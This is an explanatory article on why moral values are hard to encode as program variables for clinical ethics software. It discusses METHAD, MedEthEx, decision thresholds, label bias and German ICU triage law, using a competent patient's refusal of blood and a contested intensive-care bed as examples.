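# Why moral values are hard to turn into program variables, and which clinical decisions are easiest to automate

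## What a program needs before it can make a value-laden decision

Hospitals use computer programs to interpret medical images, analyse electrocardiograms and estimate how well a treatment will work. Most of these programs are used to answer factual questions, such as whether a tissue slide shows a tumour. Whether the patient should then have an operation is a normative question. The answer depends on both the facts about the tumour and normative values, which are what people think matters morally, such as the patient's welfare or her freedom to choose. Doctors who agree on every fact about a patient can therefore still disagree about how to treat her.

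A few researchers have tried to automate normative questions as well. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) presented METHAD, an experimental program that advises on ethical dilemmas in hospitals, in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. They knew of only one earlier attempt, a prototype that handled a single type of dilemma. Any such program works with variables, meaning quantities or categories that it can store and compute with, such as an age in years or a yes-or-no answer. Welfare and freedom do not come in that form, so somebody has to choose variables to stand for them. Somebody also has to decide which answers the program should aim at and how much one consideration counts against another.

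An automated decision goes through much the same stages whether the question is factual or normative. The program receives inputs and applies either rules that a programmer wrote or a pattern that it learned from labeled examples. It weights each factor, compares the result with a threshold, and then recommends or carries out an action. People have to make choices in advance for every stage.

### The refused transfusion

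An adult patient is bleeding heavily and will die without a blood transfusion, but would very probably recover with one. She refuses it, and she has full decisional capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate a treatment choice. Should the hospital give her the blood?

Under UK law, an adult with capacity may refuse treatment even if she dies as a result, and doctors must respect the refusal, according to the *Legal annex* published by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. Sheather (2012) discussed a real case in *Autonomy and the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment*. A young Jehovah's Witness in a sickle cell crisis refused blood products, and there was some concern that his mother, also a Witness, was influencing him. An independent doctor confirmed that he had capacity and was choosing freely, and the patient died.

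Meier and colleagues note that most ethicists agree with the law here. This makes the case a good test. The medical figures all favour transfusion, since it greatly improves survival and its risks are small. A program that uses only those figures will recommend a transfusion that most ethicists reject and the law forbids.

Textbooks usually make the patient a Jehovah's Witness, but that example is now out of date. *The End of an Absolute* (Bioethics Today, 2026) discusses an announcement that the religion's Governing Body made on 18 September 2026. Members may now accept red cells, plasma and platelets, but still not whole blood, according to *Martorii lui Iehova schimbă regulile transfuziilor*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul that draws on the BBC. The case here therefore does not specify the patient's reasons. English law does not require good ones. In *HE v Hospital NHS Trust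 and Another* (2003), Mr Justice Munby called a competent adult's right to refuse treatment absolute, whether or not her reasons are rational.

### Principles and theories

Doctors and ethics committees often discuss such cases using four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979, an approach called principlism. Beneficence is the duty to promote the patient's welfare, and non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Respect for autonomy means acting in line with the patient's own choices and values. Justice concerns the fair distribution of medical resources. A doctor must follow each principle unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. For the bleeding patient, beneficence favours the transfusion but respect for autonomy weighs against it, and the list alone does not settle which should prevail.

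Philosophers sort the more general theories of right action into three families. Consequentialist theories, of which utilitarianism is the best known, hold that the right act is the one with the best overall result. Duty-based (deontological) theories hold that an act is right when it conforms to a moral norm, whatever the result. Virtue ethics traces right action to good character. Hundreds of years of argument have not settled which family is correct, as Meier and colleagues observe, so whoever builds a moral program has to choose an ethical framework while philosophers still disagree.

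### Inputs

Some inputs are easy to measure, and others stand for things that nobody can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the difference with height and socioeconomic status. A ruler measures height with small errors, though someone still has to decide whether shoes count and whether standing height matters for a person who uses a wheelchair. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from income, wealth, education or occupation, and a researcher who uses income alone will rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low. Choosing measurable variables to stand for an abstract concept is called operationalisation.

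Jacobs and Wallach also distinguished disagreements about how best to measure a concept from disagreements about what the concept means. The two are easily confused, but disagreements about meaning are disagreements about values, even when they look mathematical, and better data will not resolve them.

For the transfusion case a programmer would probably reach for five variables.

| Variable | What a hospital can measure or record | What someone has to judge |
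|---|---|---|
| Survival gain | Death rates in similar patients with and without treatment | What extra time is worth to this patient |
| Quality of life | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Which parts of life count, and who rates them |
| Risk | Rates of side effects in earlier patients | How much risk the gain justifies |
| Decisional capacity | The patient's answers in an interview | How well she must reason before her refusal binds |
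| Stated wish | A spoken refusal or a signed document | Whether it fits this situation and still holds |

Survival gain and risk come closest to plain fact, but the figures describe groups. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The threshold model revisited* that nobody can know a treatment's benefit or harm for an individual in advance, so doctors have to use numbers from trials. The value of a survival gain is a separate matter. One patient may care little about an extra month of life that another would prize, and a treatment such as dialysis prolongs life while making it worse.

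Quality of life has physical, cognitive, emotional and social components. Questionnaires such as the SF-36 and the EQ-5D turn a patient's answers into a score. The score depends on who answers the questions. Meier and colleagues report that people who have never lived with a particular disability often underestimate how good life with it is. A score from a doctor or relative may therefore be lower than the patient's own.

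Hospitals usually record a patient's decision-making capacity as yes or no, but it depends on four abilities: to communicate a choice, to understand the relevant information, to appreciate the medical consequences and to reason about the options. People have these abilities in different degrees, so somebody has to set a threshold. Some patients will die from choices they did not understand if the threshold is low, while doctors will override patients who are able to decide for themselves if it is high.

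A moral view can also enter through the assessment itself. The Irish Times' *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* (2026) described a High Court case in which a girl from a Jehovah's Witness family refused blood. Her doctor accepted that she appeared to understand what a transfusion was and what might follow without one, but thought her "judgment is clouded by her religious beliefs", so that she could not truly weigh the information. The girl was a minor, and the judge authorised treatment in her best interests, so the ruling has little bearing on adults, but the doctor's reasoning would apply to them too. If an assessor treats a religious conviction as a failure to weigh information, "capacity: no" already includes a judgment about the patient's values, and a program that receives the entry cannot detect it.

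Even a patient's stated wish, which seems the easiest variable to store, needs interpretation. According to the GMC, a refusal recorded earlier binds doctors after the patient loses capacity if it clearly applies to the present circumstances and nothing suggests a change of mind. In *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another*, the judge allowed doctors to transfuse a woman despite her living will refusing blood. A database field that reads "refuses blood" cannot show whether the patient meant red cells as well as whole blood, or whether she would write the same after September 2026.

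A patient's recorded wishes may also never reach the person who decides. In 2017 a Jehovah's Witness in Spain, Ms Pindo Mulla, signed two documents refusing transfusion even if her life was in danger, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights* recounts. Doctors later transfused her during emergency surgery with a duty judge's authorisation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024) found a violation of her right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion, because the decision was made without essential information about her recorded wishes. No software was involved, but a program with a missing field would be in the judge's position, so its designers have to decide in advance whether to treat an empty field as consent, as refusal or as a reason to stop.

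### Labels and written rules

A label is the answer attached to a training example, which a learning program tries to reproduce. For tumour detection, pathologists label the tissue on each slide healthy or abnormal. Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, contrasted this with ethical cases, which rarely have an objectively correct solution. To train a program on such cases, somebody must still label each past refusal "treat" or "do not treat", and a court, an ethics committee and surveyed members of the public might choose different labels.

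Labels can mislead even where people agree on the aim. Some American health systems use programs to choose patients for extra care, on the assumption that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is hard to observe, so many designers used the cost of care instead. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one such program, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, according to an analysis that Jacobs and Wallach describe. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) classes this as label bias, in which the same label means different things for different patients.

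A programmer can write rules instead of using labels. Meier and colleagues give the example that if a patient is fully capable of consenting and has reached the age of majority, doctors should follow her treatment preference. This one-line rule settles the transfusion case, and anyone can read it and object to it. But the difficulty then lies entirely in deciding whether the patient is "fully capable". Many other cases depend on interacting factors, and the list of rules needed to cover them grows long and convoluted.

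Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, accept a case described in ordinary prose, so nobody has to design a form with fixed fields. A hospital that wants to use one still has to decide which answers are good so that it can evaluate the model's advice.

### Weights and the decision threshold

A weight is a number that determines how much one factor counts relative to the others. A programmer can set weights by hand or let the program find those that best reproduce the labels. Learned weights reflect whatever balance the labelled verdicts struck, even though they can look more objective. A program trained on the records of a hospital that often overrode refusals would learn to override them.

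Leaving a factor out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how much they extended life, without accounting for quality of life. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls this machine paternalism, because the designers' priorities replace those of the patient, who might have preferred a shorter, more comfortable life.

The decision threshold is the score or probability above which a program recommends action. Doctors have had a formula for one since the 1970s. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, whose model Djulbegovic and colleagues restate, asked when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease and for whom no further test is available. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of p ×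 B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

p = 1 / (1 + B/H)

and above that probability treatment is the better bet. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%. A programmer who picks 0.5 because it lies in the middle has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that missing a sick patient is exactly as bad as treating a healthy one. This holds for factual questions too, since a program that looks for melanoma also needs a threshold, and a lower one catches more cancers at the price of more false alarms.

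Djulbegovic and colleagues added the patient's own values to the formula. Their threshold is V × H / (R × M), where H is now the harm the treatment causes, M is the harm the untreated disease causes, R is the fraction of that harm which treatment prevents, and V is how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm relative to the disease's. Suppose treatment harms 2 patients in 100, the untreated disease harms 40 in 100, and treatment prevents half of the disease's harm. If the patient considers the two harms equally bad, V is 1 and the threshold is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 10%. The threshold rises to 30% for a patient who considers the treatment's harm three times as bad.

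The bleeding patient's case is hard to fit into this formula. Her diagnosis is certain, the benefit of transfusion is enormous and the medical harm is slight, so the formula recommends blood unless V is very large. A programmer could enter a huge V, which treats her refusal as an extreme dislike of transfusion. Or the programmer could add a rule before the calculation that withholds blood after a valid refusal, regardless of the other values. Both programs would withhold blood, but for different reasons, and the choice between them depends on the ethical framework.

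### Advice and action

In the last stage, the program either shows a recommendation to a clinician, who can reject it, or acts without involving one. Meier and Hein expected ethical advisory systems to support human judgement, not replace it, for the foreseeable future. A clinician who reviews a recommendation can notice what the variables left out, if she has the time and information to do so.

American regulation depends partly on that proviso. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which advisory programs are not legally medical devices. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely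 primarily on those recommendations. The agency will also consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, according to the National Law Review.

University Hospital Southampton's *Adults who refuse blood transfusion in emergency circumstances* tells clinicians to start from the position that they should respect a capable adult's refusal, even if death may follow. If a program recommends blood within seconds to a doctor who has minutes to treat a haemorrhage, its nominal advice may in practice decide the treatment, unless its designers have made it check for a refusal first.

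## The view that people must agree on values before anyone writes code

If people disagree about how to label a training case, someone has to choose a label before training starts, and the program then repeats that choice in every similar case. It seems to follow that people should settle the moral question before anyone writes code.

The best argument for waiting is that later evidence rarely shows whether a moral decision was wrong. When a program misreads a tissue slide, a pathologist can order further tests, and the course of the patient's illness may show who was right. But if a hospital respects a patient's refusal of blood and she dies, her death does not show that the hospital chose wrongly, since everyone expected it. A developer might report that a moral program matches its labels in 90% of cases, but that figure only measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels, and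 a program that matched them perfectly would repeat any mistakes they made.

Scale makes this worse, because unusual moral views built into a program affect patients in every hospital that installs it, whereas a doctor with the same views affects only her own patients, and her colleagues can argue with her. An ethics committee can also leave a question open or record a dissent, but a typical training set allows only one answer per case.

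Meier and colleagues accept most of these premises but conclude that whoever builds a moral program has to choose a moral theory without waiting for agreement, because they doubt that philosophers will ever agree on one.

### Where moral labels could come from

Meier and colleagues considered three sources of labels for METHAD: court judgments, surveys of the public and the decisions of clinical ethics committees.

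Although court judgments are definite and come with reasons, Meier and colleagues rejected them because judges often decide cases on grounds irrelevant to medical ethics, and because what is legal is not always ethical.

Surveys can reach far more people, but Meier and colleagues thought that no survey question could include all the detail of a real clinical case. The answers may also depend on how researchers ask. In a 2016 study of self-driving cars by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, which Meier and colleagues mention, most people favoured rules that minimise total casualties but preferred a car that protects its own passengers no matter what, so a developer could get either label from the same people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* adds that public opinion on moral questions can be prejudiced or mistaken.

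Meier and colleagues judged the decisions of ethics committees to be the most suitable source, but conceded that these are not morally objective either. They defended the choice by limiting the program's goal to reproducing, as closely as possible, what such committees typically recommend.

The researchers took their cases from published collections rather than from the committee at their own university hospital, to limit the influence of any one region or country. Many of these books suggested a solution. Where a book did not, the ethics team at the researchers' institute entered the decision it thought committees would most likely reach. These labels are one team's predictions, so they bring back some local influence.

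The modest goal also changes the question to what an ethics committee would probably advise, which has a factual answer that a program can get right or wrong. That answer doesn't settle what the hospital should do, and a hospital that acts on the program's advice has to assume that committees usually judge well. Somebody who wants agreement on values first can fairly reply that Meier and colleagues have left the moral disagreement for the hospital to resolve.

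### Three disagreements about one bed

Labels can also hide what people disagree about. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who will both die without it. With intensive care, patient X has a 60% chance of surviving and would then live another 20 years. Patient Y has a 90% chance and would live another 5 years. Of the five doctors who label the case, three choose Y and two choose X. A program trained on the majority's answer learns "Y", but the label doesn't show why two doctors dissented. They could have had any of three reasons.

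People may disagree about which values count. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists considerations that people weigh when they allocate scarce life-saving treatment, including the chance and length of survival, quality of life, responsibility for one's illness, usefulness to society, dependants, past injustice and age. One doctor might care only about survival, while another might give priority to a parent of young children. For a programmer, this is a disagreement about which variables the program should include.

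People may also agree on the values but not on how to measure them. Two doctors can both believe that only survival matters, but one means leaving intensive care alive and the other means being alive in ten years. Y is well ahead on the first measure but has almost no chance on the second, because even a successful treatment would give Y only five more years.

Finally, they may use the same values and measures but trade them off differently. Three simple rules give three different results. The last two columns of the table show what would happen on average if the hospital faced 100 such pairs of patients.

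| Rule | Who gets the bed | Survivors | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Y | 90 | 450 |
| Save the most expected life-years | X | 60 | 1,200 |
| Hold an equal lottery | X or Y, with a 50% chance each | 75 | 825 |

For a single pair, the expected gain is 0.6 × 20 = 12 years if X gets the bed and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years if Y does. On average, the lottery saves fewer lives than the first rule and fewer life-years than the second, but only the lottery gives both patients the same chance of treatment.

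A programmer might try to combine the first two rules by counting each survival as a fixed bonus of k years, on top of the years the patient then lives. X's score is then 0.6 × (k + 20), and Y's is 0.9 × (k + 5). The two are equal when k is 25, so the program gives the bed to X if k is lower and to Y if it is higher. Better medical data could correct the survival estimates of 60% and 90%, but it could not show whether k should be 10 or 40.

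### Why METHAD leaves out justice

Who gets the bed is a question of justice, the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, which Meier and colleagues left out of METHAD. The principle does not specify which distribution is fair, and they sort the competing answers into four groups. Libertarian theories emphasise individual freedom and choice, so the bed might go to whoever had arranged and paid for such care. Communitarian theories focus on the community's welfare, so it might go to a patient whose work others depend on. Egalitarian theories require equal access, which a lottery would provide. Utilitarian theories are based on maximising total well-being, so the bed would go to X if the extra years would be good ones.

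Health systems differ along similar lines. According to Meier and colleagues, countries with universal health care lean towards egalitarian values, while the United States has traditionally followed libertarian ideals and expects citizens to arrange their own protection. Britain's National Health Service makes care available to everyone but allocates resources largely by cost-effectiveness, using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). These multiply each year of life by a quality score from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health).

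Meier and colleagues point out that even people who agree on a theory could calculate fairness in several ways. An egalitarian could want X and Y to have an equal chance of getting the bed, which means a 50–50 lottery. She could instead want them to have an equal chance of surviving, which means a lottery that favours X by 60 to 40, because 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.9 both come to 36%.

Building in any of these answers would have required political and economic assumptions that Meier and colleagues wanted to avoid in a pilot study. METHAD therefore assesses one patient at a time and leaves questions of scarcity and cost to its user. If doctors entered X's and Y's cases separately, and both patients wanted treatment, it would probably recommend intensive care for both, even though only one bed was available.

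### Triage rules in the pandemic and after

The COVID-19 pandemic made this a practical problem. Many countries issued guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds by triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Meier and colleagues wrote that these guidelines showed how widely countries differ in what they consider just. That may overstate the contrast a little, since the 2020 comparison they cite, by Joebges and Biller-Andorno, is subtitled "an emerging international consensus". But countries could all agree to save as many lives as possible and still disagree about what counts as a life saved, which a program would also need to have defined.

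In Germany, the dispute over triage has lasted much longer than the pandemic. At first the country had only recommendations from medical societies, and people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the recommendations did not protect them from discrimination. In December 2021 the court ordered the legislature to protect them. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, noted that the ruling expressly covered only disability, but argued that such protection made sense only within a general triage law.

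Germany's parliament passed a triage law, which took effect in December 2022 as section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises its rules, which a programmer could turn into code fairly directly. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. They could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another. Two experienced doctors generally had to examine the patients independently and agree on each decision.

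Under these rules Y gets the bed, because the 20 years and the 5 years cannot count. But if X had arrived an hour earlier and was already in the bed, X would keep it. Emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged the law partly for this reason. They argued that it stopped them from saving as many people as possible in an emergency, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht kippt Triage-Regelungen*. *„Triagegesetz“* (Heller, Bartenschlager and colleagues, 2023) reported that social associations, lawyers and ethicists were equally dissatisfied with the law.

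The court declared section 5c void in a decision published in November 2025. According to the Library of Congress, the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, and the federal parliament had no power to pass it because such rules are a matter for the German states. The judges therefore never decided whether the triage criteria themselves were acceptable. A developer who labelled this judgment as a verdict against the criteria would have misread it, which supports Meier and colleagues' doubts about using court rulings as labels.

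The 2021 order still stands, so somebody has to write new rules. Bremen's medical association welcomed the end of the old ones in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose treatments is a high priority"; Ärztekammer Bremen, 2025). Berlin's government told the city's parliament that it would work with the other states on a coordinated rule (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025). In January 2026 the Christian Democrats in Bremen's parliament proposed a motion calling for a binding state rule and an interim one until common standards exist (Bremische Bürgerschaft, *Menschenwürde garantieren*, 2026).

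In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, was still calling for action by the states. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* accepts short-term survival as the only criterion but rejects the way section 5c would have used it. The alliance argues that if several patients each have a real prospect of surviving, doctors should not rank them by how good that prospect is, because ranking carries a particular risk of discrimination. Under this rule a hospital could not prefer Y's 90% to X's 60%, since both have a real prospect. The alliance did not propose another way to choose between them.

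It also differed on what the variable may include. Under its rules, other illnesses should count only if they directly affect whether the patient survives intensive care, and doctors should not use standard frailty scales. A program that estimated survival from old hospital records could easily break these rules even if its programmers had deleted every field for disability and frailty, because it might infer much the same information from other entries, such as a wheelchair order or a care home address.

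German experience is a good argument for waiting, because a program that followed section 5c would have lost its legal basis within three years. But while people wait for agreement, the doctors still have one bed and two patients. Without a statute or program to guide them, they will follow a professional recommendation or their own judgement, and these also rest on disputed values. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that a program at least forces people to state those values openly, and contrasts this with transplant committees that meet in secret. If a hospital wrote down k = 10, its critics could dispute that specific number.

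### Whether leaving out justice is itself a moral choice

In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) object to METHAD's omission of justice. They also want to use computers in bioethics, but they deny that developers can avoid questions of justice at any stage, from design to use. They think it is unethical to propose an algorithm without considering justice, because social, economic and political history is closely tied to the other factors in a moral decision. They point to unequal access to critical care and vaccines during the pandemic, and note that a program like METHAD would operate within the same unequal system.

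For example, suppose X's chance of survival is only 60% because X could never afford treatment for a chronic illness. A program that gives the bed to whichever of the two patients is more likely to survive would then penalise X for that lack of care, even though it has no variable for justice. METHAD does not compare patients, but it uses the expected benefit of treatment, so the same problem could weaken its recommendation to treat X.

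The objection is weaker in other cases. When a patient refuses blood and the hospital has plenty, nobody else loses anything by her choice. Meier and colleagues say that distributive justice matters little in most discussions of individual patients, and they seem to be right about cases like this one. They did discuss procedural justice, meaning fairness in how people reach a decision, and wanted representative training cases, a process that users can follow and a result they can override.

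Leaving justice out is therefore a moral choice, and it matters more when patients are competing for treatment or when the user forgets what the program omits. Rahimzadeh and colleagues worry that people will rely too much on such programs, partly because the first evidence people see tends to influence their later judgements. A doctor who enters X's details first and receives a strong recommendation to treat might give X the bed before properly considering Y.

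Their own remedy does not require universal agreement. They want the training data to include the values of patients, families and communities, and they want people to stay in control. As a working example, they describe the Data Use Oversight System, software that helps committees decide who may use people's genetic data. Researchers apply on a standard form, and the committee compares the proposed use with machine-readable terms taken from the participants' consent. Every applicant gets the same review, can often predict a refusal and has clearer grounds for appeal.

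This works because the participants have already decided what others may do with their data. They did not need to agree with one another, since each person's consent covers only her own data. An adult's refusal of blood is similar because it covers only her own treatment. Consent cannot decide who gets the intensive-care bed, because X and Y may both consent to treatment and only one of them can have the bed.

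### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on theory

Prior agreement on values may also be unnecessary because people often reach the same verdict for different reasons. A utilitarian might respect a competent patient's refusal of a blood transfusion because patients who feared forced treatment would avoid hospitals. A duty-based ethicist might respect it because the patient has a right to decide what happens to her body. Both would label the case "do not treat", and a developer could use that label without knowing which theory is correct.

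Hospitals already depend on this kind of agreement. Meier and colleagues note that ethics consultants could not spend every day debating fundamental theories, and that Beauchamp and Childress drew their principles from everyday moral convictions so that people could analyse cases while the theoretical dispute continued. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise notes that people widely accept medicine's main goals of prolonging life and improving its quality.

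People can agree on labels for many cases, but they are least likely to agree on the cases where a hospital most wants advice. A program trained only on agreed cases would have to extrapolate to the disputed ones, and there would be no agreed labels to check its answers against. The bed case is disputed, and the four principles do not resolve it. As Meier and colleagues acknowledge, principlism avoids the conflict between the major ethical theories, but a similar conflict reappears within the principle of justice.

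Some allocation decisions are easier. Suppose Y had the 90% chance and the 20 years, while X had the 60% chance and the 5 years. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years would then both favour Y, and the value of k would no longer matter. A program could make a recommendation whenever both rules give the same answer and return the other cases to a committee. Its designers would need people to agree on a range of acceptable rules, which is easier than agreeing on one. The Deutscher Behindertenrat and supporters of lotteries would still object, even to recommendations that satisfy both rules.

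*Ethics of AI in Medicine* recommends working towards such a range through collective reflective equilibrium. This method aims to make public preferences and ethical theories as coherent with each other as possible, without simply following what the public prefers. It might rule out some ways of allocating the bed, such as by social status, but it does not guarantee that everyone would settle on the same k.

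## The view that the four principles can be made computable

Researchers who build programs to give hospitals moral advice think they can start before philosophers agree. Such a program could use the four principles as its variables and learn from past cases how much each should count.

Meier and colleagues chose principlism for METHAD because it provides factors that are common to many types of case. An abortion and a child's chemotherapy raise different problems, but in both a doctor can ask how much the treatment would help, what harm it might do and what the patient wants. A program can therefore use the same form for both cases and learn from them together. Other approaches to medical ethics are harder to put on a form. Casuistry compares a new case with earlier ones that have clear answers, and narrative ethics starts from the patient's own story.

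The principles also have wide support. Meier and colleagues cite the British doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon, who holds that all doctors can accept them whatever their culture or religion. Other ethicists disagree, and Meier and colleagues concede that METHAD is suitable only where people accept guidance from the principles. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) compared METHAD with a rival framework, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which judges a situation by the person's character, the act itself and its results. That model borrows from all three families of moral theory, whereas principlism tries to avoid choosing between them.

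Beauchamp and Childress did not rank their principles, so a programmer cannot look up how much autonomy counts against beneficence. People who want to make the principles computable try to estimate the missing weights. If ethics committees balance the principles fairly consistently, a program given enough of their decisions should be able to estimate the weights they use, even if no committee member could put them into numbers.

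*PrinciplismQA* (2025) also uses the principles to test how well large language models, which were not designed for ethics, handle moral questions in clinical decisions.

### MedEthEx: a rule for one dilemma

The first attempt at a program of this kind was MedEthEx, the prototype that Meier and colleagues knew of when they began. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), an ethicist and two computer scientists, wrote that they wanted to make ethics computable partly to prevent harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines. They expected the work to benefit ethics as well as computer science.

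MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The researchers scored both options on non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from −2 (a serious violation of the duty) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction). They then told the program which option was right in a few example cases. MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule consistent with every example. The rule it found was that the health worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

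When the patient who is bleeding heavily refuses a transfusion, the rule requires the health worker to accept her refusal if it is fully autonomous. The size of the medical benefit makes no difference, because the worker may challenge her only if both conditions hold. If she refuses only because she wrongly believes that most donated blood carries HIV, her decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would let her die, so the worker should talk to her again. The rule does not authorise a forced transfusion even in this case.

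The rule is easy to read, but people still have to assign the scores. Its output may depend on whether someone rates a frightened patient's refusal as "fully" autonomous, or a lost benefit as severe.

MedEthEx also covered a narrow range of cases. It later gained a scenario about reminding patients to take their medication, but Meier and colleagues wanted a program for the many other dilemmas that reach ethics committees. They pointed out that a competent patient's refusal of treatment is one of the less controversial dilemmas, because the law protects it. They also doubted that logical rules would work on a larger scale, partly because such rules allow only true or false, while committees often give more qualified answers.

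### The questions METHAD asks

To find METHAD's inputs, Meier and colleagues looked for the factors that usually matter when ethics committees discuss cases. They settled on a form with 20 factors per case, because a longer one would have taken too much time to fill in and a shorter one would have produced advice too general to be useful. A doctor can complete the form alone or with the patient.

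The program's first input is the patient's current health. For beneficence, the next inputs are how much the treatment would extend the patient's life, how much it would improve their quality of life, and how likely each gain is. Another input is what would probably happen without treatment, which is the baseline for judging those gains. Patients can use a slider to show whether they care more about a longer life or a better one.

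METHAD does not include a questionnaire for measuring quality of life. The best questionnaire depends on the illness, so users choose one themselves and enter the resulting score.

The questions about non-maleficence mirror those about beneficence. The user enters how much the treatment could shorten the patient's life or reduce its quality, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk. Both principles are therefore measured by length and quality of life, with gains counted under beneficence and losses under non-maleficence. As a result, some harms have no field of their own. If doctors hold a patient down to treat her, METHAD can count her distress only if somebody enters it as a loss in quality of life.

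Autonomy needs more questions because patients cannot always speak for themselves. The user rates the patient's decisional capacity as full, moderate, marginal or absent. Meier and colleagues call the two middle options experimental. They added them to the usual yes or no because some ethicists argue that doctors should give weight to the preferences of patients who lack full capacity. The form also asks whether the patient is an adult.

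If the patient's capacity is impaired, METHAD should use an advance directive, in which the patient recorded her wishes earlier. The user rates how well it fits the present decision. If no directive applies, the program should take into account the view of a surrogate, usually a close relative, and the user rates how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient would want, only the answers about benefit and harm should count.

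This order follows standard medical guidance, but Meier and colleagues expected the program to learn much of it from examples. For instance, they write that METHAD should learn to give more weight to a directive that fits the situation well. They also say that doctors should normally follow a valid directive unconditionally, but giving a directive more weight cannot guarantee that the program will follow it.

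METHAD has no questions about justice, which its designers left out to avoid making political and economic assumptions.

### From answers to a recommendation

METHAD processes the answers with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named factors (nodes) joined by weighted links. Its map has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes hold facts about the case, others represent principles, and an output node holds the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). This leaves fewer than 20 nodes for the 20 answers, so the program must combine some answers before they enter the network, perhaps by multiplying a gain by its likelihood.

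Each link is positive or negative. For example, greater patient capacity raises the value of the autonomy node (a positive link), while a treatment that lowers quality of life reduces the value of the non-maleficence node (a negative link).

The program then updates the network in rounds. In each round, a node takes the value of every node that feeds into it, multiplies each value by the weight of the link, and adds up the results. An S-shaped function converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In the basic version of the method, which matches the description by Meier and colleagues, the calculation is

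new value = f(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cx))

v₁ and v₂ are the values of the nodes that feed into this one, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of their links, and c controls how steep the S-shaped curve is. Some versions also add the node's own previous value to the total. The rounds continue until the values stop changing.

A network of three nodes, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The first node is the expected benefit of a transfusion, set at 0.9. The second is 1 if the patient has validly refused the transfusion and 0 if she has not. Both feed into the third, the recommendation. The link from benefit has a weight of +0.8, and c is 5.

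| Situation | Contribution of benefit | Contribution of refusal | Total | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts blood | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| She refuses, and the link has a weight of −0.6 | 0.72 | −0.60 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| She refuses, and the link has a weight of −0.9 | 0.72 | −0.90 | −0.18 | 0.29 |

METHAD counts 0.5 or more as approval, so it recommends transfusing her against her will in the second row but not in the third. The two rows differ only in the weight given to her refusal.

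This small network settles after one round because both inputs feed directly into the output. METHAD has nodes between its inputs and output, so information takes longer to arrive. Meier and colleagues plotted the output for a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. It first rises steeply because of the medical benefit, then falls below the threshold once the patient's refusal and full capacity take effect.

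### Where the weights come from

Meier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a method of trial and error that imitates evolution, to find the 54 weights. The program starts with a pool of complete sets of weights, chosen at random. It runs the training cases through each set and compares the results with the labels. It then combines the most accurate sets to make a new generation, occasionally adding random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

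If the label for the refused transfusion is 0, the second row of the table is wrong by 0.65 and the third by 0.29, so the algorithm would favour the third set of weights, even though it has no information about why a refusal matters.

Another way to set weights is to ask experts. *FCMpy* (2021) describes general software for fuzzy cognitive maps that converts experts' verbal ratings of each link into a number between −1 and 1. Each term, such as "strong" or "weak", covers a range of numbers. The software combines these ranges according to how the experts answered, then reduces the result to one weight.

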